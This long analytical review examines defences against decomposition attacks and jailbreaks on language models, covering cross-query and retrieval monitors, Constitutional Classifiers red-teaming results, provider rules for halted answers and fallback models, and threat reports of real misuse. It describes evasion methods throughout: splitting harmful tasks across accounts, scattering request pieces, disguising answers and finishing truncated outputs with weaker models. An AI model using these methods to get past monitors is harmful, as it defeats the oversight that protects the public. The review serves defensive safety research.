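Brown and colleagues report detection as an AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On single requests, Llama Guard scored 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for pieces of divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Adding the memory of 30 requests raised the score for divided questions to 0.79. The memory helped Llama 3 70B more, raising its score from 0.71 to 0.86, as that model is better at reasoning over several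 requests.

These improvements still don't produce a monitor that a provider could safely use to block people. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. The "false positive rate" of 81% to 87% they list for this setting is the share of flags that were wrong. The paper doesn't give the share of harmless users who were flagged.

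A monitor that reads only the requests in a series can block one before its answer begins, so the blocked request leaves no truncated answer. But the attacker keeps every earlier answer. If the monitor recognises a six-part task at the fifth request, the attacker has four complete parts and can ask a finishing model for the other two. If the monitor also reads the answers, the provider must choose, as Sun and colleagues describe, between delaying the text and letting the user keep whatever appeared before the block.

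### Searching every conversation

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes a monitor that doesn't rely on accounts. The provider keeps a bank of past requests. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each request into a list of numbers, and is trained so that requests serving the same hidden aim get similar numbers. When a new request arrives, the monitor retrieves the past requests with the closest numbers. A larger language model then reads the new request alongside the retrieved ones, infers the most likely overall task and judges whether that task is harmful.

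With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the monitor recognised 49.5% of requests from harmful tasks when it retrieved one neighbour and 76.5% when it retrieved five. In both cases, more than 91% of its flags were correct. With a larger judge, Qwen3-14B, the monitor made fewer incorrect flags but recognised only 58.5% of these requests with five neighbours.

Both figures come from favourable conditions. The bank contained only pieces of divided tasks, some harmful and some harmless, with no ordinary traffic. For each request, the search could also return any other piece of the same task, including pieces an attacker would send later. When a live monitor checks the second request in a series, there is only one earlier piece to find, so it would probably miss more of the early requests than the test suggests.

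A separate test added 50,000 real user requests to the bank but measured only the retrieval. The closest neighbour belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time, so ordinary traffic apparently caused little confusion. Adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each request tested cut this rate to 77.2%. With further competing tasks in the bank, the five retrieval models found a correct closest neighbour for 51.3% to 62.2% of requests from harmful tasks, compared with at least 88.0% of requests from harmless ones. Nobody has measured how often the complete system would flag an ordinary user.

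The main alternative is a sequential monitor, which follows one user's requests through a continuous conversation and judges them cumulatively. Chen, Joshi and colleagues take this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* uses the data from that paper and acknowledges that sequential monitors can be effective when the whole history is visible in one conversation. It compares its retrieval model only with other retrieval models, not with a sequential monitor.

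| | Sequential monitor | Brown and colleagues' monitor | Retrieval defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | The current conversation | 30 requests per account | A bank of past requests |
| Links requests by | Conversation | Account | Estimated common aim |
| Loses track when the attacker | Starts a new conversation | Opens a new account | Sends requests that resemble other people's |

One experiment gives a rough estimate of how much perfect linking would improve detection. When the researchers gave the Llama judge five requests known to come from the same task, it recognised 77.5% of the harmful cases, barely more than the 76.5% it recognised with retrieved neighbours. False accusations fell, with 94.9% of flags correct instead of 91.2%. A sequential monitor gets correctly linked requests automatically, along with their order, but the judge seems to have been the bottleneck in this test.

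A sequential monitor can't mix one person's requests with a stranger's, so it should also avoid the errors that such mixing causes. It needs little storage, but the text it has to judge may grow with every message. The retrieval defence reads a handful of requests each time, however long the history is, but the provider must store and search the whole bank. It needs more compute than its 22 million parameters suggest, because a judge with 4 to 14 billion parameters still has to read every group.

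### Separate accounts

An attacker can avoid both a sequential monitor and an account-based one by sending each request from a different account. Sun and colleagues proved that even an ideal defender can't reliably stop such an attacker, and their experiments show that practical defences do worse. They built 91 tasks whose success a computer can check, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same pieces that the tasks require. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

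All ten defences tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. One of the ten had exact information about what each request would contribute to a task, so a better understanding of the requests would not have been enough.

*TwinGate* (2026) reports more optimistic results. Its monitor works on mixed traffic without information about who sent each request. It matches requests that appear to share a purpose, and it reportedly beats other defences by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues ran an adapted version in their own experiments. The results differ mostly because of the harmless requests used in the tests. Matching by purpose works well if few ordinary users want the same pieces as the attacker. Sun and colleagues deliberately included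 many ordinary users who did, which makes the test harder and, for dual-use topics, probably more realistic.

Brown and colleagues reply that rotating accounts has drawbacks for attackers. Each account may need its own payment method or identity check, and providers could adopt know-your-customer rules like those for banks. Frequent switching may also look unusual. They add that Anthropic disrupted a real espionage campaign partly by banning the accounts involved, although the report doesn't state how the attackers had divided their requests between accounts. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' conclusion and means that a cross-query monitor's strength depends as much on how hard it is to open an account as on the monitor itself.

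### Privacy and harmless users

A monitor that links more requests has to store more of them. A sequential monitor needs only the conversation the model is already reading. A searchable bank of everyone's requests raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data and who may see it, which *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists as unsolved. It points out that some services already retain past conversations to personalise their answers, so the technology exists. But people who agreed to that have not necessarily agreed to have their questions compared with strangers' questions for signs of crime. Brown and colleagues' memory of 30 requests per account intrudes less, though it selects the requests a user might least want anyone to keep.

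Harmless users are the harder problem because there are so many of them. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and a monitor catches 90% of the attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A precision of 91% in a test where harmful tasks are common is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on a service where they are rare.

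A provider can investigate flagged users further instead of blocking them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* presents its method as a tool for monitoring and triage. In the example, a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave 81 attackers and about 100 harmless users, few enough for people to review. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Any check based only on the requests is likely to flag a chemistry student who has asked about several steps of the same process, so the second check will often repeat the first one's mistake.

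## Human red-teaming of classifiers that halt responses

Red-teamers try to defeat a system to help its developer find weaknesses before real attackers do. Unlike most of the automated attackers in the experiments above, human testers can change their whole approach after a failure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed results for Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that halts responses.

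The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that defeat a system's safeguards on most target questions in a domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project, so a jailbreak that unlocks one answer is much less useful than one that unlocks nearly all of them.

### The first generation

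*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines two detectors. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers. A streaming classifier reads the response but not the request. Like StreamGuard, it makes a forecast, estimating at each token whether the complete response will be harmful, and it stops the response when its score passes a threshold. A language model generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

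Anthropic tested this generation in three ways, each with a different set-up.

| Test | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on a prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test of a revised version | 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public demo | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

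Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a strategy that got a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten questions. A language model compared each answer with a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant passed on more than six questions, even across several reports. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

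The revised version covered only chemical weapons and refused far fewer harmless requests. The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from testing this version with generated attacks, not from human red-teaming.

The universal jailbreak came from the public demo in February 2025. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that no participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal. A later Anthropic summary attributes the jailbreak to "a bug bounty program", which is easy to confuse with the earlier bug bounty program.

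The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a provider could normally update them or investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

### Text that escaped before the stop

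Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the streaming classifier stopped harmful responses early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from the automated attacks. When only the streaming classifier caught an attack, the researchers cut the output at the token where the classifier's score passed the threshold and had a language model judge the truncated answer. The model judged 117 of these answers harmful, which they report as 1.17% of attempts.

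That percentage is low partly because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier blocked, which produced no truncated answer. If the streaming classifier alone caught 1,000 attempts, then 11.7% of the truncated answers were harmful. At most 330 complete harmful outputs got through, so the 117 harmful truncated answers increased the number of harmful texts reaching the attacker by at least a third. The judge considered each truncated answer separately, and nobody tried to complete or combine them.

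A software error in the bug bounty gives further evidence that timing matters. It let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 95 words, after the classifier flagged a response. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced its success to this error.

The input classifier may prevent many truncated answers from appearing. On a sample of requests from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Each classifier's apparent contribution depends on the order in which they were added, since the streaming classifier might have stopped many of the same attacks by itself.

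Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate what partial answers are worth in a long project. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that the guarded system gives full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average success rate per step is then

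0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The chance of completing 50 steps in a row is about 7.7% at 95% per step and about 0.0002% at 77%. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, the typical reduction is about 100,000-fold. They call the model illustrative, and it allows the attacker only one try at each step. If the attacker could reach 90% per step by asking again or filling the gaps with a finishing model, the chance of completing all 50 would be about 0.5%, which is only about 15 times lower than at 95%.

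### Reading the request and response together

Further testing exposed weaknesses in judging requests and responses separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attackers scattered parts of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the request.

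Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two detectors with an exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model answers, then keeps reading the request together with the response as the model writes it. If the model reassembles scattered pieces in its response, the classifier reads the assembled text and can detect a harmful aim that was hard to recognise in the request.

This only works within a single exchange. In decomposition, the attacker combines the answers outside the service, so this classifier never processes the pieces together. Recognising them would require a monitor that works across queries.

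An exchange classifier should also make it harder to get the rest of a halted answer by pasting the truncated answer into a new request. The classifier would read both the pasted text and the continuation, whereas a response-only detector would read only the continuation, which might look harmless. This follows from the design, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure it.

The final system uses two stages to reduce computation. A probe, a very small detector that uses the model's internal numbers, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of their scores to determine whether to stop the response.

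The probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless response. Its training also lets it treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the response later becomes harmful. The first streaming classifier, by contrast, learned to predict the eventual outcome from the opening. Both features of the probe should reduce false alarms, but they may also make truncated answers slightly longer.

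The automated tests in the second paper can't show whether this happens. They used about 7,000 exchanges recorded during red-teaming and, like the F1 scores for SCM, counted even a stop near the end as a success for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

### Vulnerabilities per query

Cunningham and colleagues ran red-teaming campaigns on four systems, beginning with their own implementation of the first generation. The last two columns show the share of live traffic each system refused and how much compute it used relative to that first system.

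| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 100,000 queries | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions. As in the earlier bounty, an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded one. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of its eight answers passed. The query totals include the many failed attempts participants made while developing their strategies.

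These rates count strategies rather than single responses, so they are not miss rates. If a tester gets 10,000 harmful responses from the model and the classifier lets 200 of them through in full, the miss rate is 2%. But if those 200 answer only five of the eight questions, the tester has found no high-risk vulnerability.

The discovery rate is also a poor guide to how often attempts succeed once someone has found a working strategy, since that person may get most further answers within a few attempts. Putting 1 in 198,000 into the repeated-attempt formula would therefore give a meaningless result and could make the system look far safer than it is.

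The counts are also too small to rank the four systems reliably. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first generation, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found across both systems about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system gives about 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first generation, a result at least that favourable would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. So the newer designs are probably better as a group, but the data don't establish which one is best.

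Even that conclusion assumes that the campaigns were comparable. Before testing the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading criteria and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes may have helped participants find more vulnerabilities, in which case the later systems improved more than the table suggests. But the new questions may have been harder, which would have the opposite effect.

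Participants estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four strategies that passed on all eight questions against the first generation. The only strategy that passed on all eight against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, but it did not pass on all eight questions.

Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

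### What an attack costs in capability

An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the more damaging attack, but about half under the other. An attacker can choose the least damaging attack available, so this variation matters more than the average score of about 41%, which on its own would suggest that attackers have to accept a severe loss. Two examples aren't enough to establish how small the loss could be, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

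The bounty grading probably captured only part of this loss. An answer can contain the expected terms and still be wrong, and Sharma and colleagues found that some participants scored well simply by producing very long answers. They believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

### False alarms and computing costs

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87% between the two generations, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, but the two figures were measured differently. The 0.38% is an increase of about 19 refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025.

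The improvement looks much smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first generation, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less traffic than the final one. The saving in compute is clearer. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1%. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed, and the larger classifier runs on only a small share of exchanges.

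If false alarms were random and occurred in 0.05% of responses, an honest user with 1,000 responses would have about a one in 6,000 chance of losing the account in the earlier example, where accounts are closed at the fifth halt. But false alarms are unlikely to be random. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would run a much higher risk than the average user.

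The rate also depends on how cautious the provider chooses to be. Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, more cautious than those for earlier models and accepted more false alarms as a result. It later adjusted the model's biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests.

### Later tests and the limits of red-teaming

Tests by government institutes have since confirmed that such classifiers can be defeated. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack, run from accounts exempt from bans, succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and it recommends monitoring across many requests. Anthropic reports that work with CAISI and AISI produced a universal jailbreak, which it used to improve its safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests of leading models, Davies (2025) said that testers had broken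 every system, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

If determined attackers can eventually defeat a safeguard, the time and skill they need are more informative than whether anyone succeeded. Red-teaming can estimate these only for people like the participants. The first bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of one from an unguarded model, so participants had less reason to look for better answers. A well-funded group might work longer and would have no reason to report what it found.

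A lack of successes is also weak evidence unless the testing was extensive. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the public demo of the first generation found one in about 3,700 hours. If the final system were no stronger, and people found universal jailbreaks at the same average rate, they would still have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

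The vulnerability counts also don't measure what an attacker gains over other available tools. A draft scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes this, along with how many tasks a jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

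Participants in these campaigns could have resampled or reused truncated answers throughout, but none of the campaigns measured how much this helped. One strategy in the public demo passed the last question only because the participant fed parts of the answer into the system, but Anthropic doesn't say whether those parts came from halted responses. A provider could measure the effect of truncated answers by comparing two similar groups of testers on the same questions, one that sees the text produced before each stop and one that sees only a notice that the response was halted.

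## How providers treat a halted answer

When a provider halts a response, it must also decide what happens to the text already sent, whether another model may finish the response, and what the next attempt costs. Anthropic publishes its rules in the documentation for its API, the interface that connects developers' software to Claude. The documentation describes intended behaviour, not how often a classifier fires too late or how many people get around the rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude under largely the same rules, but they and OpenAI may treat halted answers from their own models quite differently.

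### The refusal code and the text left behind

When a streaming classifier halts a response from Claude 4 or a later model, the response ends with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a model that declines on its own does so in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company began documenting a second field on May 28, 2026, which names the policy area behind the stop. By autumn the field covered five categories: cyberattacks, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and other harms.

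A developer with a harmless request can use the category to understand why the response stopped. An attacker can also use the category and the stopping point to guess which passage triggered the classifier, though this probably reveals little, since attackers know what they asked for.

When the service halts an answer, the developer already has any text it streamed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to "treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it". This is sensible advice for an honest developer, whose software might otherwise run half a program, but a developer who is the attacker can ignore it. Discarding the text is also too late if the application has already shown it to a user.

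Anthropic also tells developers to reset the conversation before continuing, a rule it already had in September 2025. They can remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or clear the history. If they do neither, they will get further refusals. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the refused material is still in the history, so sending it to the same model triggers the classifier again.

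The statement most relevant to resampling is that repeating a refused request to the same model "usually" brings another refusal. This doesn't give a miss rate, since "usually" could describe a system that halts 70% of repeated requests or one that halts 99.9%. The reset also applies only to one conversation, and Anthropic suggests that developers reword harmless requests that set off a classifier.

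### Handing the answer to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model available to all customers, with classifiers that check both requests and responses. The same day, it introduced an optional fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers when a classifier stops Fable 5. Developers had to name the fallback model themselves until July 24, when Anthropic added a setting that chooses one according to the category of the refusal. Some categories, such as attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, have no recommended fallback, so those requests remain refused.

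The table shows what happens when a classifier stops a response partway. A fallback model that the provider has approved finishes the answer. Whether this model receives the truncated answer depends on the developer's choice of a streamed or non-streamed response.

| | Streaming request | Non-streaming request |
|---|---|---|
| Text written before the stop | Stays in the response | Anthropic leaves it out |
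| What the fallback model works from | The request and the partial text | The request alone |
| What the developer receives | The partial text and a continuation by the fallback model | A new answer by the fallback model |

Developers can also write the retry themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that a refusal may include a token that cancels the extra cost of moving a conversation to another model. The token lasts five minutes and works only for the organisation that received the refusal. Often, when a refusal interrupts a response, the token also lets the developer start the fallback model's reply with the truncated answer. The rest of the request must match the refused one, and Anthropic's *Messages* reference requires the added text to be what the first model streamed before the refusal. AWS documents the same rule for Claude on its own platform.

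This fallback is prefix continuation with the provider's permission, but the user can't add their own text or choose just any model to continue the answer. By autumn 2026, Anthropic allowed fallback from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5.

### Whether the handover is safe

Anthropic explained on August 7, 2026, that it uses the biology fallback because Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities that they couldn't find anywhere else. Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it can't help such a user as much. The classifier therefore restricts access to Fable 5's additional ability rather than to biology as a whole, and Anthropic still sends dual-use questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

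That reason is based on comparing the two models when each works alone. On a streaming request, Opus 5 may also have the beginning of Fable 5's answer, so the handover is safe only if Opus 5 stays below the level of concern with that text. In the invented table above, the medium finishing model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly alone and 52 with truncated answers. If the provider's limit were 45, this model would be an acceptable fallback for non-streaming requests but not for streaming ones.

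Several features of the design should keep the gain small. An early stop leaves little to build on, and the fallback model can also decline. Anthropic passes on only the text of the partial answer, not the reasoning behind it. That restriction may matter a lot, because the stronger models' reasoning let weaker models nearly match them in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

An attacker could also give the truncated answer to an open-weight model, so passing it to the fallback model adds danger only if that model would finish it better. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, came out on May 28, 2026. If open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by about four months, its advantage over them in general ability may have been small by autumn, though its advantage in biology could be larger.

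But the fallback model starts partway through a reply, where safety training had much less effect in the prefill experiments. Its capability may also be only slightly below the level of concern. Anthropic says it sets safeguards according to each model's capability, and its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a biology classifier among the differences from Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 has that classifier because it is more capable, the level of concern lies somewhere between the two models. A truncated answer from Fable 5 might then be enough to help Opus 5 exceed that level.

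Anthropic could use the two kinds of request it already offers to test how much a truncated answer contributes to the fallback model's answer. It would take dangerous requests on which a classifier stopped Fable 5 partway, have the fallback model answer each one with and without the partial text, and ask experts to grade the results. The contribution would be the difference between the grades.

Such cases are probably a small share of real handovers. Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology requests at launch, including many harmless ones, and the August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A student whose question about cell division set off the classifier is better off if Opus 5 finishes the answer than if they get only half of it.

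### A bypass that other models could match

Anthropic used a similar argument about capability in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

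Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025.

If those tests are right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing that other models couldn't supply. In the three-way comparison, the finishing model alone would score as well as the strong model does without its safeguards. That would largely settle how useful this particular output was, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The bypass's value depends on the most dangerous task it could unlock, and researchers who want to prove that a safeguard fails can stop at a modest example.

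Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but its post gives no details of how the company checked. The post also doesn't explain whether the other models searched for the vulnerabilities unaided or were first pointed to the right code, which would make the task much easier. Anthropic ran the tests itself, at a time when it badly needed to get its models back on sale. It adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI's judgement is about Fable 5's safeguards and doesn't confirm what the other models could do.

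Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Someone who kept trying could still get through, but Anthropic says the result may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

When the new classifier flagged a request, Anthropic sent it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 declined, the classifier did little to keep this output from anyone. Anthropic argues that it deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a bypass that unblocks only low-risk requests does little harm.

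### What another attempt costs

By September 2025, Anthropic was already charging for text it streamed before a refusal. Its treatment of refusals that come before any text has changed twice since then. On June 2, 2026, it stopped charging for them and left them out of customers' rate limits, the caps on how much they can use the service in a given time. For a while, then, attackers could make attempts that were refused before any text without paying for them or using up their rate limits.

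On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for such refusals in three categories: biology, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. Anthropic says the purpose is "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. Early refusals in the cyberattack category are still free, presumably because honest security researchers would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes. Refusals in every category now count against rate limits.

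The charges for refused requests are small. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, costs $8 per million input tokens, so a refused biology request of 1,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents and 10,000 of them cost $80. At this price, the roughly 198,000 red-team queries to Anthropic's final classifier system would have cost about $1,600 in total if each had contained 1,000 tokens and been refused immediately. Attacks that rely on very long requests would cost more. In the earlier example, where an account costs five dollars and closes after five halts, 10,000 halts would cost the attacker $10,000 in accounts, so losing accounts could deter attackers much more than token charges.

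After a conversation falls back from the stronger model, Anthropic sends later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided the developer still has fallback switched on. It recognises the conversation by a short code computed from its text. Anthropic says it does this to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail, but warns that the stronger model may run again at any time. The rule probably reduces repeated attempts within one conversation, but it does not prevent them in a new one.

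Many people use Claude through another company's product, and banning that company's account would cut off all of them. Since October 20, 2026, these companies have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request comes from, so Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer alone. This could help with someone who keeps triggering halts on a large platform, provided the platform identifies its customers correctly and a banned customer can't just sign up again.

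Customers who use Fable 5 or its successors must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. That would give a cross-query monitor a month of requests to compare, though the release notes don't give this as the reason.

### The end of prefill

Anthropic used to offer prefill as an ordinary feature. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping introductory remarks and for keeping Claude in character during role play. Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, doesn't support it. Fable 5 returns an error when a developer tries it, and the *Migration guide* says Fable 5.1 does too. Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, can also return an error.

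The release notes give no reason for the change, so it shouldn't count as evidence that Anthropic was trying to stop people from completing halted answers. Even so, users of these models can no longer use a truncated answer as a prefill, though they can still paste it into an ordinary message.

Anthropic withdrew the feature starting with new releases, so older models keep it until they retire. Sonnet 4.5, which predates the change, is due to retire on November 30, 2026. Newer models allow it only in the handover after a refusal, and Bricken and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 normally doesn't allow this kind of continuation.

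### Checks on edited history

Claude often reasons before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". The developer sends them back with the next message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. On September 1, 2026, with the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic began checking whether anything before a thinking block had changed since Claude produced the block. If the developer has edited an earlier message, the instructions or the list of tools, the API returns an error. At first, the check applied by default only to accounts created on or after August 31. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9, it applies to every account.

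The stated purpose in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is to protect against distillation, here meaning training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before a thinking block.

The check would be a poor defence against someone trying to complete a halted answer. Developers can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks, and the edited request then goes through. Removing the latest message after a refusal shouldn't trigger the check, because it changes nothing before the earlier blocks.

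Distillation matters indirectly for halting because it can produce models that are better at finishing a cut-off answer. Anthropic warns that a distilled model can inherit Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be large, even when the training uses only outputs that the original model's safeguards allowed.

Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use that block. This makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban. Anthropic can't protect a truncated answer this way because it is plain text that a user can copy to any account or model.

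## Reported misuse assembled from separate requests

Experiments on decomposition show what an attacker could do, but evidence of actual misuse comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. Several describe people building something harmful out of separate requests, though usually with too little detail for an outsider to check.

### Malware built from small requests

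OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The malware was disguised as a tool that adds a crosshair to video games.

The developer used ChatGPT for help with fixing errors, adding features and setting up the server that controlled infected computers. The developer already knew Windows well, and OpenAI believes they used ChatGPT to work faster. OpenAI described the malware's abilities as not particularly novel and found no evidence that the malware was widely distributed.

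OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding the accounts, but doesn't say which signals it relied on or how many accounts there were. It banned them and worked with the code-hosting site to remove the fake tool. Because the developer used ChatGPT, OpenAI had a chance to discover the malware at what appeared to be an early stage.

OpenAI linked this developer's accounts, unlike those of the attackers in Sun and colleagues' theorem. The link was probably easier to find because the developer worked on the same program from every account. OpenAI describes the account switching as a way to avoid attention, and it doesn't say whether ChatGPT would have refused the same requests from a single account. The case is therefore good evidence that people spread work over accounts, but weak evidence that doing so got around a safeguard.

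A case from October 2025 is closer to decomposition as the experiments define it. ChatGPT refused a group's direct requests for malicious content, so the group asked for separate pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the group then "likely assembled" these into malicious tools. The report says "likely" because OpenAI couldn't verify what happened outside its service. This group used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code.

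OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group any ability it couldn't have got from public sources. If that is right, the pieces saved the group time but added almost nothing to what it could do with its other tools.

OpenAI's full October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, also describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Each account worked on one narrow job, and many were active during the same short periods. The activity resembled a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI could see some of the separate jobs, but it found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs used in that campaign.

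Many of these requests would have been harmless coming from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each interaction by itself. A cross-query monitor is based on the same idea.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes works for the Chinese state. In September 2025, the company discovered that the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

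The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also tracked the overall attack and combined the results. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each task appeared legitimate by itself, and the agents weren't shown the wider malicious purpose.

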